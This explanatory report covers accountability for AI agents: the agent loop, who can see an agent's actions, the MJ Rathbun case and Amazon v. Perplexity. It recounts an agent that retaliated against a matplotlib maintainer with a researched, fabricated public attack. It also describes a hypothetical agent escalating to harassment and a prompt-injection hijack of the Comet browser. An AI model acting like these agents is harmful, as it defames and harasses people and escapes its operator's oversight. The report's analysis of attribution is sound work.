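# AI agents that act online: who is responsible, and how their actions can be traced to an operator

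## How an agent differs from a text generator, and why that affects responsibility

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. People use agents to write and run code, buy goods, send messages and post on websites, often without approving each action. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its goal. When an agent does harm, the people harmed can usually see what it did and from which account, but not who the operator is. Attribution means linking the action to the operator. Accountability also requires that others can identify the operator, and that the operator must answer for what the agent did and face consequences for it.

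The problem was smaller with earlier language models because a person stood between the model's text and the world. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that someone who uses a text or image generator stays largely in control, because they decide whether to use it, pick the model and set it a narrow task. Kolt sees an agent as an actor and no longer a mere tool. Whether or not one accepts the word "actor", the way an agent works shows where the person is no longer involved.

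### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when somebody wraps it in an ordinary computer program that acts on what it returns. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, call this wrapping scaffolding, and include in it extra prompts, memory, planning routines and access to outside tools. A run goes roughly like this:

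1. The operator writes a goal. The program puts it into a text for the model, along with a list of the tools on offer, such as a browser, a command line or an email account.
2. The program sends that text to the model. This is a model call. Usually the model runs on the computers of a model vendor, a company that hosts it and logs each call against an account.
3. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to open a page, run a command or send a message.
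4. The program carries out the request. The page loads, or the message goes out.
5. The program adds the result to its running record and sends the longer record back to the model, which returns the next tool call. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead, or when the program reaches some limit on time or money.

After the first step, an agent can continue without human involvement. A designer can require human approval for some actions. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) gives the example of a financial agent that needs human authorisation for any transaction above a set sum. But somebody has to choose to set that requirement, and each pause for approval uses up some of the time the agent saves.

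Memory can separate an agent's actions from the instructions that led to them. Within one task, the running record serves as short-term memory. Many agents also save notes and reload them in later sessions, so a remark from March can shape a message in June. With scheduled tasks, a timer can start the loop, every morning for instance, without a new instruction. An agent can also start sub-agents and give each one part of the goal. Chan and colleagues warned that stopping a harmful agent might then require stopping its sub-agents too, and that no method existed for telling when an agent had created one.

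Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night of such work to the second. One session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, managed the work and wrote no code. For each of 11 features of a phone app in turn, it started a new agent, approved that agent's plan, had one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI review the result, and merged the change. The run took 14.6 hours, and the model was working for only 26% of that time. Software did the approving and reviewing that night. The run also used models from two companies, so neither company's logs would cover the whole job.

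Long runs like this are getting easier to find. By the account of rulestack (2026), in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a single prompt kept an agent going for 23 hours with 22 long-lived sub-agents. These are developers' reports of single runs, and the best-known systematic measurements are of something else. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the difficulty of the tasks that agents can finish, and expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. For each agent METR fits a curve of the form

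log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are constants for that agent. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the right-hand side equals zero. METR warns readers against taking it for the time an agent can act alone; on tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026) summarized the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reporting that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the length of task they can complete keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. He also reported that most of the human times in the new set are estimates and that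 the models still did worse than people on work that needs judgment.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are too tidy. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates built on METR's data are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for the work its staff give to models, and 41 times longer than Google's.

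For responsibility, the horizon is best read as the amount of work an operator can hand over in one instruction with an even chance that it gets done. If Naam is right, that amount is much smaller in practice. That does little to reduce the risk to third parties, though, because an agent that fails at its task has still sent messages and run commands.

### One instruction, carried out twice

Suppose a developer wants people to use a free software library she has written. She types "promote my software library" into a text generator, which returns an announcement. She reads it and deletes a claim about speed that she cannot support. She then logs in to a forum, notices a rule against advertising, softens the tone and posts. She might do the same on two more sites before she loses interest. She has read everything the public sees, and it all appears under her name.

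Now she gives the same four words to an agent that has its own email address and its own accounts on a code host and a social network. Its first tool call might be a search for projects that could use the library. The next forty might each propose a change to somebody else's code, replacing a rival library with hers. The agent posts announcements, writes again to maintainers who have not replied, and, when one refuses, publishes a complaint about him. In 2026 an agent did publicly attack a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Such behavior doesn't require a malicious instruction. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar escalation by a hypothetical customer-retention agent whose goal is to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people.

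In the version with the text generator, the developer pressed "post" and so chose to publish these sentences in this place. Anyone who objected could fairly say that she meant to. With the agent, she intended promotion, but nothing shows that she intended the complaint. Tang and Saadé describe human intent as growing more abstract and more distant in time from what the system does, so that accountability can no longer be tied to a single click.

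When a person has to publish a text generator's output, they can catch mistakes before they do harm. With an agent, as Tang and Saadé point out, a mistake in the plan becomes a wrong action, and the plan may run to completion before anyone notices. The person's competence also used to help filter out mistakes. Chan and colleagues observe that an agent's performance depends less on its user's expertise, which is a large part of the appeal, but it also means that someone who couldn't judge one proposed code change can send out forty.

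Agents also act faster than people. Chan and colleagues note that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human is aware of them. A person posting by hand gets through only a few sites in an evening, reads the replies and feels any embarrassment they cause. Many websites have relied on that limit without writing it down.

The developer could avoid these losses by reviewing each message before the agent posts it, reading the logs every morning, or capping the number of posts. But the agent keeps posting unless she steps in, whereas with the text generator nothing was posted unless she did it herself.

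### Who is in the chain, and what each party can see

More companies are involved with the agent than with the forum post. Chan et al. and Chocron et al. describe most of them, using slightly different names.

| Party | Part in the chain | What it can usually see of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Nothing, if others host the model |
| Model vendor | Hosts the model and answers its calls | Text in and out of each call, with time, session and account; not what the agent does elsewhere |
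| Maker of the agent framework | Publishes the scaffolding | Usually nothing, since the software runs on the operator's machine |
| Agent provider | Supplies a ready-made agent to users | Potentially the instruction, the model's output, the tool calls and the customer's account |
| Operator | Sets the agent running and gives it its goal | Whatever the agent's logs hold, if anybody reads them |
| User | Types requests to an agent | The conversation and its visible results |
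| Platform | Runs the website or service on which the agent acts | Accounts, network addresses, timing and content on its own site; not the goal, the vendor or the vendor's account |

One company can fill several of these rows. OpenAI, for example, trains models, hosts them and sells ready-made agents. A person who tells a ready-made agent to book a flight is both its user and its operator for that task. But when a customer complains to a shop's service agent, the customer is only a user, and the shop is the operator.

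How an agent can be traced to its operator depends on who built the agent and where its model runs. If the developer with the library built her own agent on a vendor's model, the account with the vendor is hers. If she used a ready-made agent, the account behind the model calls may belong to the agent provider, and someone tracing the agent then has to ask the provider which customer was using it. If she runs the model on her own hardware, there is no vendor account to trace.

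The platform is normally where the harm appears, but it has the least information about who or what acted. Kolt describes OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, as typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser, much as people do. Tang and Saadé add that even a system's administrators may be unable to tell whether a person, an agent or both performed an action.

When agents still sometimes struggled with simple tasks, Chan and colleagues argued that governing them would require "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get this information. Two years later agents are far more capable, but Chocron and colleagues find that victims, platforms and vendors still lack a technical way to link an agent's behaviour to its operator.

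### Which software acted, who set it running, and who should answer

Arguments about an agent's conduct tend to treat three questions as one: who or what is acting, on whose behalf it acts, and who is to blame. Tang and Saadé at least separate the first two, and the third needs to be separated from both.

Identifying the software that acted, such as a particular coding agent calling a particular model, could help a platform decide what to block. But it doesn't identify the operator, because everyone who has installed the agent uses the same software.

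A person or an organisation sets the agent running. In the example, it was the developer with the library. An account at a model vendor is good evidence of who did it, but not proof, because people share and steal accounts.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about who should answer for the harm. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that meets a hostile instruction on a web page and begins sending out private data. The owner started the agent, a stranger wrote the instruction, and the agent provider may have left the agent vulnerable to it. Identifying the owner does not settle how to divide the blame among the three. Chocron and colleagues class harm as unintentional when the operator did not seek it, but leave open whether the operator is still responsible.

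The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which suggests that the user is responsible. Kolt notes that the Restatement qualifies this rule with the words "at present", and that scholars disagree about whether it should still apply as software becomes more autonomous.

### What older bots did not do

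A fair objection to all this is that programs have bought advertising and traded shares for decades with nobody approving each act. In the Flash Crash of 2010, as Tang and Saadé recount, trading algorithms reacting to one another temporarily wiped out roughly $1 trillion of market value before prices steadied within minutes. Speed and unintended harm did not begin with language models. Chocron and colleagues also concede that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use the same accounts and networks, leave much the same traces, and are as difficult to investigate as human attackers.

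But the older bots, though fast, were narrow. Tang and Saadé point out that they had fixed objectives and a tightly bounded set of actions, so an observer could mostly list in advance what they might do and how they might fail. A trading bot could sell shares in a millisecond, but it could not write to a stranger and try another approach after an unwelcome reply. Agents can do such things at machine speed. Tang and Saadé write that an agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions across several services.

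The evidence about an agent's actions is also often split between two companies. A script run on a home computer did no reasoning, so no outside company had a record of any. When a vendor hosts an agent, it often has a record of the reasoning behind each act, linked to an account. But the platform where the agent acted has the record of the act itself, and a complaint from the platform gives the vendor no efficient way to find the right session among the many running at once. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive signals that the vendor can search for in its logs.

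They accept that investigators can solve such cases today by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Their objection is that each incident takes a separate inquiry across several organisations, and agents will produce incidents faster than people can work through them. They compare this to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and the backlog grew even as the responsible US agency processed record numbers. The comparison makes the worry plausible, but it concerns software flaws and does not show how many agent incidents went untraced.

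Traditional methods of investigation help least when the operator did not intend the harm. In a fraud case, an investigator can look for whoever gained. In another of Chocron and colleagues' examples, a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods a company's servers with requests. Nobody gains, and the operator may not know it is happening. The operator would probably switch the agent off within minutes of hearing about it, but the company, which can see the traffic, has no way of knowing whom to contact.

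## The anonymous agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, by name. He wanted to know who was running it. He could see its account, code and blog, but none of them led to a person. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) is the first of four posts about the case on his blog. Most of what is known about the case comes from those posts, so Shambaugh is both the victim and the main investigator.

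### From a closed request to a public attack

The agent went by MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers keep and discuss their code. On 10 February it opened a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can accept or refuse. Longterm Wiki's copy of *PR #31132* shows a small edit that replaced one function for stacking columns of numbers with a faster equivalent where the swap was safe. In the benchmarks the agent cited, the change cut running time by 24% in one case and 36% in another.

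Shambaugh had found and measured that speed-up himself. He explained in his second post that he had then written it up as a "good first issue", a task that a project sets aside for newcomers, and that the write-up took him longer than the fix would have. Matplotlib also required a human in the loop for any new code who could show that they understood the change. So he closed the request. In his explanation, which Mossdorf quotes in *WTF*, he pointed to the agent's website, where it called itself an AI agent. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine and that they would not have merged the code anyway.

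The agent replied on GitHub with a link to a new blog post. Willison (2026), in a short note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduced the comment, in which the agent told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder". For the blog post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the wider internet for personal information about him. It attributed his decision to insecurity and a fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent drew lessons from the episode, including "Fight back".

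The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. It continued to offer code to other projects, including the mathematics library SymPy. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, report that SymPy's AI policy covered people using AI tools, on the assumption that a human was responsible for each contribution.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair that attributed invented quotations to him. It withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations. In his third post, Shambaugh treats this as a case of accountability working, because the outlet corrected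 the record, its reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to be angry with. At that point, nobody had come forward as the agent's operator.

### The operator's account

Shambaugh asked people running agents of this kind to check whether this one was theirs. A claimant could stay anonymous, but he wanted proof of control. The claimant would send him a unique, unguessable string of characters, then post the same string from one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the sender controlled the account, but not the sender's name or who had been instructing the agent on the day of the attack.

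Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the operator posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. Posting there is evidence of control, much as posting a key is. According to the statement, which Shambaugh reproduced in his fourth post, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. Its job was to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests.

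The operator used OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that the program runs on the user's own machine, accepts models from any company and stores its data locally, with no central server between user and agent. The makers of OpenClaw therefore had no log of what MJ Rathbun did. The operator had installed it on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from their own files, and had given it its own accounts. These are sensible precautions against an agent leaking its owner's personal data, but they also removed most of what might have connected the agent to its owner. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

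The operator kept the agent going by telling it to set its own timed reminders to check for mentions, look for projects, write code, open pull requests and respond to issues. The operator also asked it to post often on its blog, preferring to read about its work there instead of getting messages from it, so the agent's progress reports went straight to the public.

The operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. The agent reported at least some of the comments on its pull requests to the operator, who usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and recalls replying only that the agent "should act more professional" when it passed on the angry reactions. In the statement, the operator does not explain why the agent then ran for six more days.

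### The personality file

An OpenClaw agent reloads a set of notes at the start of each session, including SOUL.md, a file that describes its personality in plain English. Both the operator and the agent can edit this file, and the default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," addressed to the agent.

MJ Rathbun's copy opens by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions are to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech, and not back down when right or be intimidated by humans or other AIs. The file doesn't mention matplotlib, retaliation, or looking into people who refuse the agent's code. It also doesn't contain a jailbreak, which is contrived text used to get a model past its safety training. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" even discourages personal attacks, with an instruction not to be an asshole or leak private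 information, though it adds that everything else is fair game.

That rule was probably too vague to help. The agent used public information and presented the attack as a protest against discrimination, and a model could easily write such an attack without treating it as a breach of the rule. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. If it is genuine, someone who wanted a blunt and persistent coding assistant could have written most of it without expecting trouble.

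It may not be genuine. The agent published its own copy in a later post, which matches except that it lacks the last several lines. The match is weak corroboration because whoever controlled the agent controlled both copies.

### What the activity record can establish

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public history from GitHub, and Shambaugh built a fuller version. The history shows the agent active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into this period, which also includes the pull request and the apology. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

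The account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, which is good evidence that software was running it but much weaker evidence about who chose to attack Shambaugh. Scheduled tasks would leave the same trace whether or not the operator had sent the agent a message in the seventh hour, and GitHub's public history does not show private messages. Shambaugh also sorted the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, and he concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

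Timing and style make it likely that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the operator's statement, but like the earlier clues, they don't show whether a person asked for the attack. The agent researched the maintainer and produced two posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have by hand. Its posts are full of dashes, bold type and headings, while the operator's statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. The statement also uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

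### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh set out three explanations in his fourth post and put a probability on each.

| Explanation | His odds | Evidence he gives beyond the activity record and style |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The operator's denial; the agent's comments that guidance came only afterwards; an apology and no further attacks, which fit badly with trolling; little reason to expect the story to spread |
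| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose story nobody can check; six days of silence and a half-hearted apology; the means to message the agent throughout; hype around OpenClaw that rewarded a dramatic story |
| A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; people posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

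He also mentions that somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story starting to spread widely. That would give an operator a motive, though he thinks it more likely that unconnected opportunists created it.

Shambaugh's 75% covers two possible histories of the personality file. In one, the operator wrote it to be combative, and the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote those lines. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself. Many of the lines read like a model's prose, the agent had spent time on Moltbook, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator supplied several lines and the agent added to them.

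Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* offers a little outside evidence of how much agents change such files. In it, another OpenClaw user reports that their agent left most of its file in the stock version and added a short section on things it had learned. This shows that agents do edit these files, but one case with a different owner doesn't establish how much MJ Rathbun changed its own.

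The 75% is his personal judgement. It makes the autonomous explanation nearly four times as likely as the directed one, which he puts at 20%. Most of the technical clues barely change that ratio, because they are about as likely under either explanation. They are strong evidence against a human impostor but hardly any evidence against an operator who gave an order. The evidence for the autonomous explanation over the directed one is largely the apology, the absence of other victims, and the operator's and agent's own accounts.

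The agent's own statements are very weak evidence. In one comment, it said that its operator had told it after the incident to work things out with maintainers and not waste effort arguing, but it also named itself as the one who had deployed it. Shambaugh called this confused in his third post and advised against relying on it, yet his fourth post lists the agent's comments about late guidance among the evidence for autonomy. Odds of four to one in favor of autonomy therefore look somewhat generous. Autonomy is still the more natural explanation, because the attack fits an agent that had a file instructing it to push back and whose posts nobody checked.

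Several readers were less persuaded that the agent had acted alone. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that the human is to blame in any case. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought the attack's tone differed too much from that of the agent's other posts, and suspected that a person was role-playing through it. Willison thought the behaviour looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone, but added that a person could trivially prompt one to do it while staying in full control. The operator's messages to the agent would resolve most of this uncertainty. The agent's session files should contain them, and the companies that hosted its models should each have some of them in their logs.

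### Whether it matters who decided

Shambaugh thinks the question of whether a person ordered the attack gets more attention than it deserves. He calls the choice between bad actors with swarms of agents and badly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference". If a person ordered the attack, anyone can now produce targeted harassment with little effort, and one person with a hundred agents could reach thousands of victims. If nobody ordered it, ordinary software attacked someone who obstructed it.

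He is right as far as his reputation goes. A stranger or an employer who finds the post reads the same accusations no matter who ordered them, and correcting them takes the same work. He spent hours writing a reply on the day of the attack.

But by his own account, the distinction also mattered to him for his physical safety. He says he was well prepared because he already knew an AI agent had written the rant, not an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. Someone who told an agent to research and shame him would be more like that human than a negligent experimenter would. He puts the chance that a person chose to attack him at one in four, which is high for a victim deciding whether to call the police.

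A reader who signed as "ag" raised a different objection, that people who use AI benefit when others can't easily tell their bad behaviour from the machine's. An operator who meant harm can claim to have been careless, and the claim is hard to disprove while only the operator holds the logs. The same reader disputed Shambaugh's argument that ChatGPT or Claude would have refused such a request on their own websites, saying that a person could ask for an emotional response to discrimination instead of a hit piece.

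The answer also affects what should happen next. A careless operator will probably switch the agent off once somebody complains, but a malicious one can start another under a different name. Intent also matters for legal claims such as defamation and negligence. Shambaugh's argument is still a good reason to trace the operator, because under the first two explanations nothing else can happen until somebody finds that person, but these differences make it a weaker reason to stop asking what the operator did.

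### What GitHub could do

Nearly all the visible events took place on GitHub's systems. The agent opened the pull request, left its comments and published its blog through GitHub's command-line tool, and the blog was hosted on github.io, GitHub's web hosting service. GitHub could therefore connect the attack to the pull request with certainty, and would ordinarily hold the account's email address and the network addresses it connected from. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes such records as weak because websites' logging and sign-in systems assume that an identifiable human is carrying out each action. That assumption may not hold in this case, since the email address may have belonged to the agent.

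GitHub could have suspended the account and taken down the blog. Matplotlib's policy, as Manita and Amari summarise it, prohibits autonomous agents and provides for banning them and reporting them to GitHub. A suspension would have stopped MJ Rathbun, but not an operator willing to register again. Shambaugh instead asked GitHub's representatives to leave the account in place as a public record. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by his fourth post the account had become inactive. He does not say who stopped it, but the agent's last post about its configuration was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests that the operator shut it down.

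The operator's name is still not public. The AI Incident Database's entry for *MJ Rathbun* lists an "Unknown deployer" and an unidentified underlying model. In November 2026, Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and linked to Shambaugh's first post.

### What Shambaugh asks for

Shambaugh wants policy on identifying AI agents, holding operators liable, tracing agents to their owners, and obliging platforms to enforce these rules. In his own case, identification alone would have added little, since MJ Rathbun's website already called it an OpenClaw agent and he closed the request for that reason. No one could have been held liable without a link from the account to a person, which he lacked. The platform was the obvious place to start looking for that link.

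He calls the agent untraceable, but his evidence doesn't show that. He could not make GitHub or the model companies open their records, and investigators with that power might have found the operator. If the operator's several model providers were hosting the models, each could at least have cut off its own service. He had first argued that no central actor, including the large AI companies, could shut such agents down, because they run on free software on personal computers.

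Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive. A public register of operators would have revealed the operator's identity regardless of what Shambaugh wanted. Under a rule that let him demand a name through a court or a platform, he could still have chosen whether to pursue it.

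## Amazon v. Perplexity: who acts when an agent uses a customer's account

Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him but could not find out who was running it. Amazon had nearly the opposite problem with Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon knew whose account each order came from, but Comet did not indicate whether the customer or the Assistant was shopping. Amazon asked Perplexity to make the Assistant identify itself, Perplexity refused, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

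### How the Assistant shops

Suppose a customer logged in to Amazon types "buy the cheapest black ink for my printer" into the Comet browser, which runs on her own computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction, such as to click on the search box. The browser carries it out and requests the next page from Amazon, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, quotes the judges who later heard the case on appeal, who stressed that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

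Perplexity's servers decide what to do, and the customer's computer does it. Amazon receives requests from that computer, along with the cookies that keep the customer logged in. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis by a former Mozilla employee, describes an agent that has access to all of a user's passwords and cookies as "basically the user". The agent can use these credentials without sending them to the model's servers, just as a person can stay logged in without reading a cookie.

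Perplexity says that Comet users' login details stay on their devices and never reach Perplexity's servers (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Four days before Perplexity gave that assurance, Amazon's lawyer objected in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Both statements can be true, because Perplexity could reserve the right to collect this information without using that right.

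A year earlier, according to Kaba, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, which risked making returns difficult for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms. The Buy with Pro accounts identified Perplexity but not the customer behind each order. Comet uses the customer's own account, so the account doesn't show that Perplexity is involved.

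### The user-agent string

Browsers send websites a line of text called a user-agent string, which indicates which browser is requesting the page. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon accused Perplexity of having its agent pose as a human customer using Chrome. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

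A browser may borrow another browser's name for ordinary compatibility reasons. Many sites read the user-agent string and switch off features for some browsers, so the makers of new browsers imitate established ones. Chrome's own string includes "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari" for this reason. Comet uses the same open-source base as Chrome, so a site that works in one should mostly work in the other. But compatibility can't be the whole explanation. Chrome's string also includes its own name, and Perplexity could presumably have kept that whole string and added "Comet" to the end.

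Even a string that named the browser would not have given Amazon quite what it wanted, because people also use Comet by hand and the string would look the same whoever was clicking. To show the difference, it would have to change whenever the Assistant took over. Any program can also copy a plain-text string, so it would help identify companies that are willing to be recognised but would be nearly useless against a fraudster. Cryptographic signatures on agent traffic would make such a label harder to forge.

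### Why Amazon wanted disclosure and Perplexity refused

Kaba argued that a shop needs to recognise agents so it can monitor them, restrict harmful conduct and talk to the companies that supply them. He cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in what it reads for instructions from its user. Educated Guesswork recounts a demonstration by Brave, which makes a competing browser. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and text planted on the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract their email. On Amazon, a seller could hide such text in a product photo. Kaba also complained that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery.

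Educated Guesswork takes the security problem seriously but doubts that it explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browser flaws can be just as damaging and card fraud is already common. Amazon also has a commercial interest. It sells prominent places in its search results, and an agent can skip the sponsored products. It also has its own shopping tools, and PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that one of them buys from other companies' websites. These interests don't make an attack through a product photo less likely, but they give Perplexity reason to suspect that Amazon would use disclosure for more than security.

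Perplexity answered on 4 November 2025 with a blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation*. In a passage that Sneos (2025) reposted, it argued that the Assistant visits a site with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and therefore "must be indistinguishable from you". If a site can tell which customers use an assistant, it can treat them worse. In another passage, which Customer Experience Dive quotes, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor".

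In a statement, Amazon instead likened Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. Neither this comparison nor the one to a hired assistant fits well. A delivery app usually deals with the restaurant in its own name, while a Comet user buys in hers. But Comet also sends images of the store's pages to Perplexity and waits for instructions, which a hired assistant doesn't usually do with an outside company.

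Much of the disagreement is about what Amazon may do once it knows an agent is shopping. Telling Amazon does not itself harm the customer, but she loses the use of the agent if Amazon then blocks it, however well it behaves. If Amazon cannot tell agents from people, though, it cannot treat a hijacked agent differently from a customer who shops quickly. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and also limit a shop's grounds for blocking them. Amazon's lawsuit could not produce such a rule, because Amazon sued under laws against breaking into computers.

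### From a blocked browser to an appeal court

By Kaba's account, Amazon first noticed the Assistant in its store in the summer of 2025 and asked Perplexity in early August to identify it. When Perplexity refused, Amazon put up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got round it. Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until Monday 3 November to comply. Amazon sued the next day under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

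On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued, though she thought the question was close. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had permitted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put the order on hold on 17 March, before it took effect, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

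At the hearing, the appeal judges were openly unsure how to describe what Comet does. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested one way to frame it was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which matters because the CFAA covers only intentional access. On 4 August the court rejected the key analogy and vacated the injunction.

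### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

To win a civil claim under the part of the CFAA that Amazon relied on, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges addressed only the word "accessed", which they took to mean entering a computer system. They held that only a person, which in law includes a company, can do that.

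The judges reasoned roughly by elimination. Perplexity had not accessed Amazon, because its servers only received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent instructions back to it. The Assistant could not have accessed Amazon either. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' view that, however advanced, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left the customer, who had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

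Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power Ventures had used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the decision as holding that a platform may shut out a third party even if users willingly shared their passwords, and that a company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the law. Kaba had quoted the court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" would be no excuse, and Perplexity's release of a new version of Comet within 24 hours of a block looks like an example of it.

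The judges distinguished the 2016 Power Ventures case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray adds that the 2016 decision was mainly about authorisation and assumed access without much analysis. So a platform can still withdraw a third party's permission, but this only helps under the CFAA if the third party itself accesses the platform.

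The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that, on Amazon's theory, customers who helped Perplexity get in might be committing a crime. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. On harm, Cooley reports that the judges found Amazon's evidence about poor prices and products weak and abstract, and its security concerns unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

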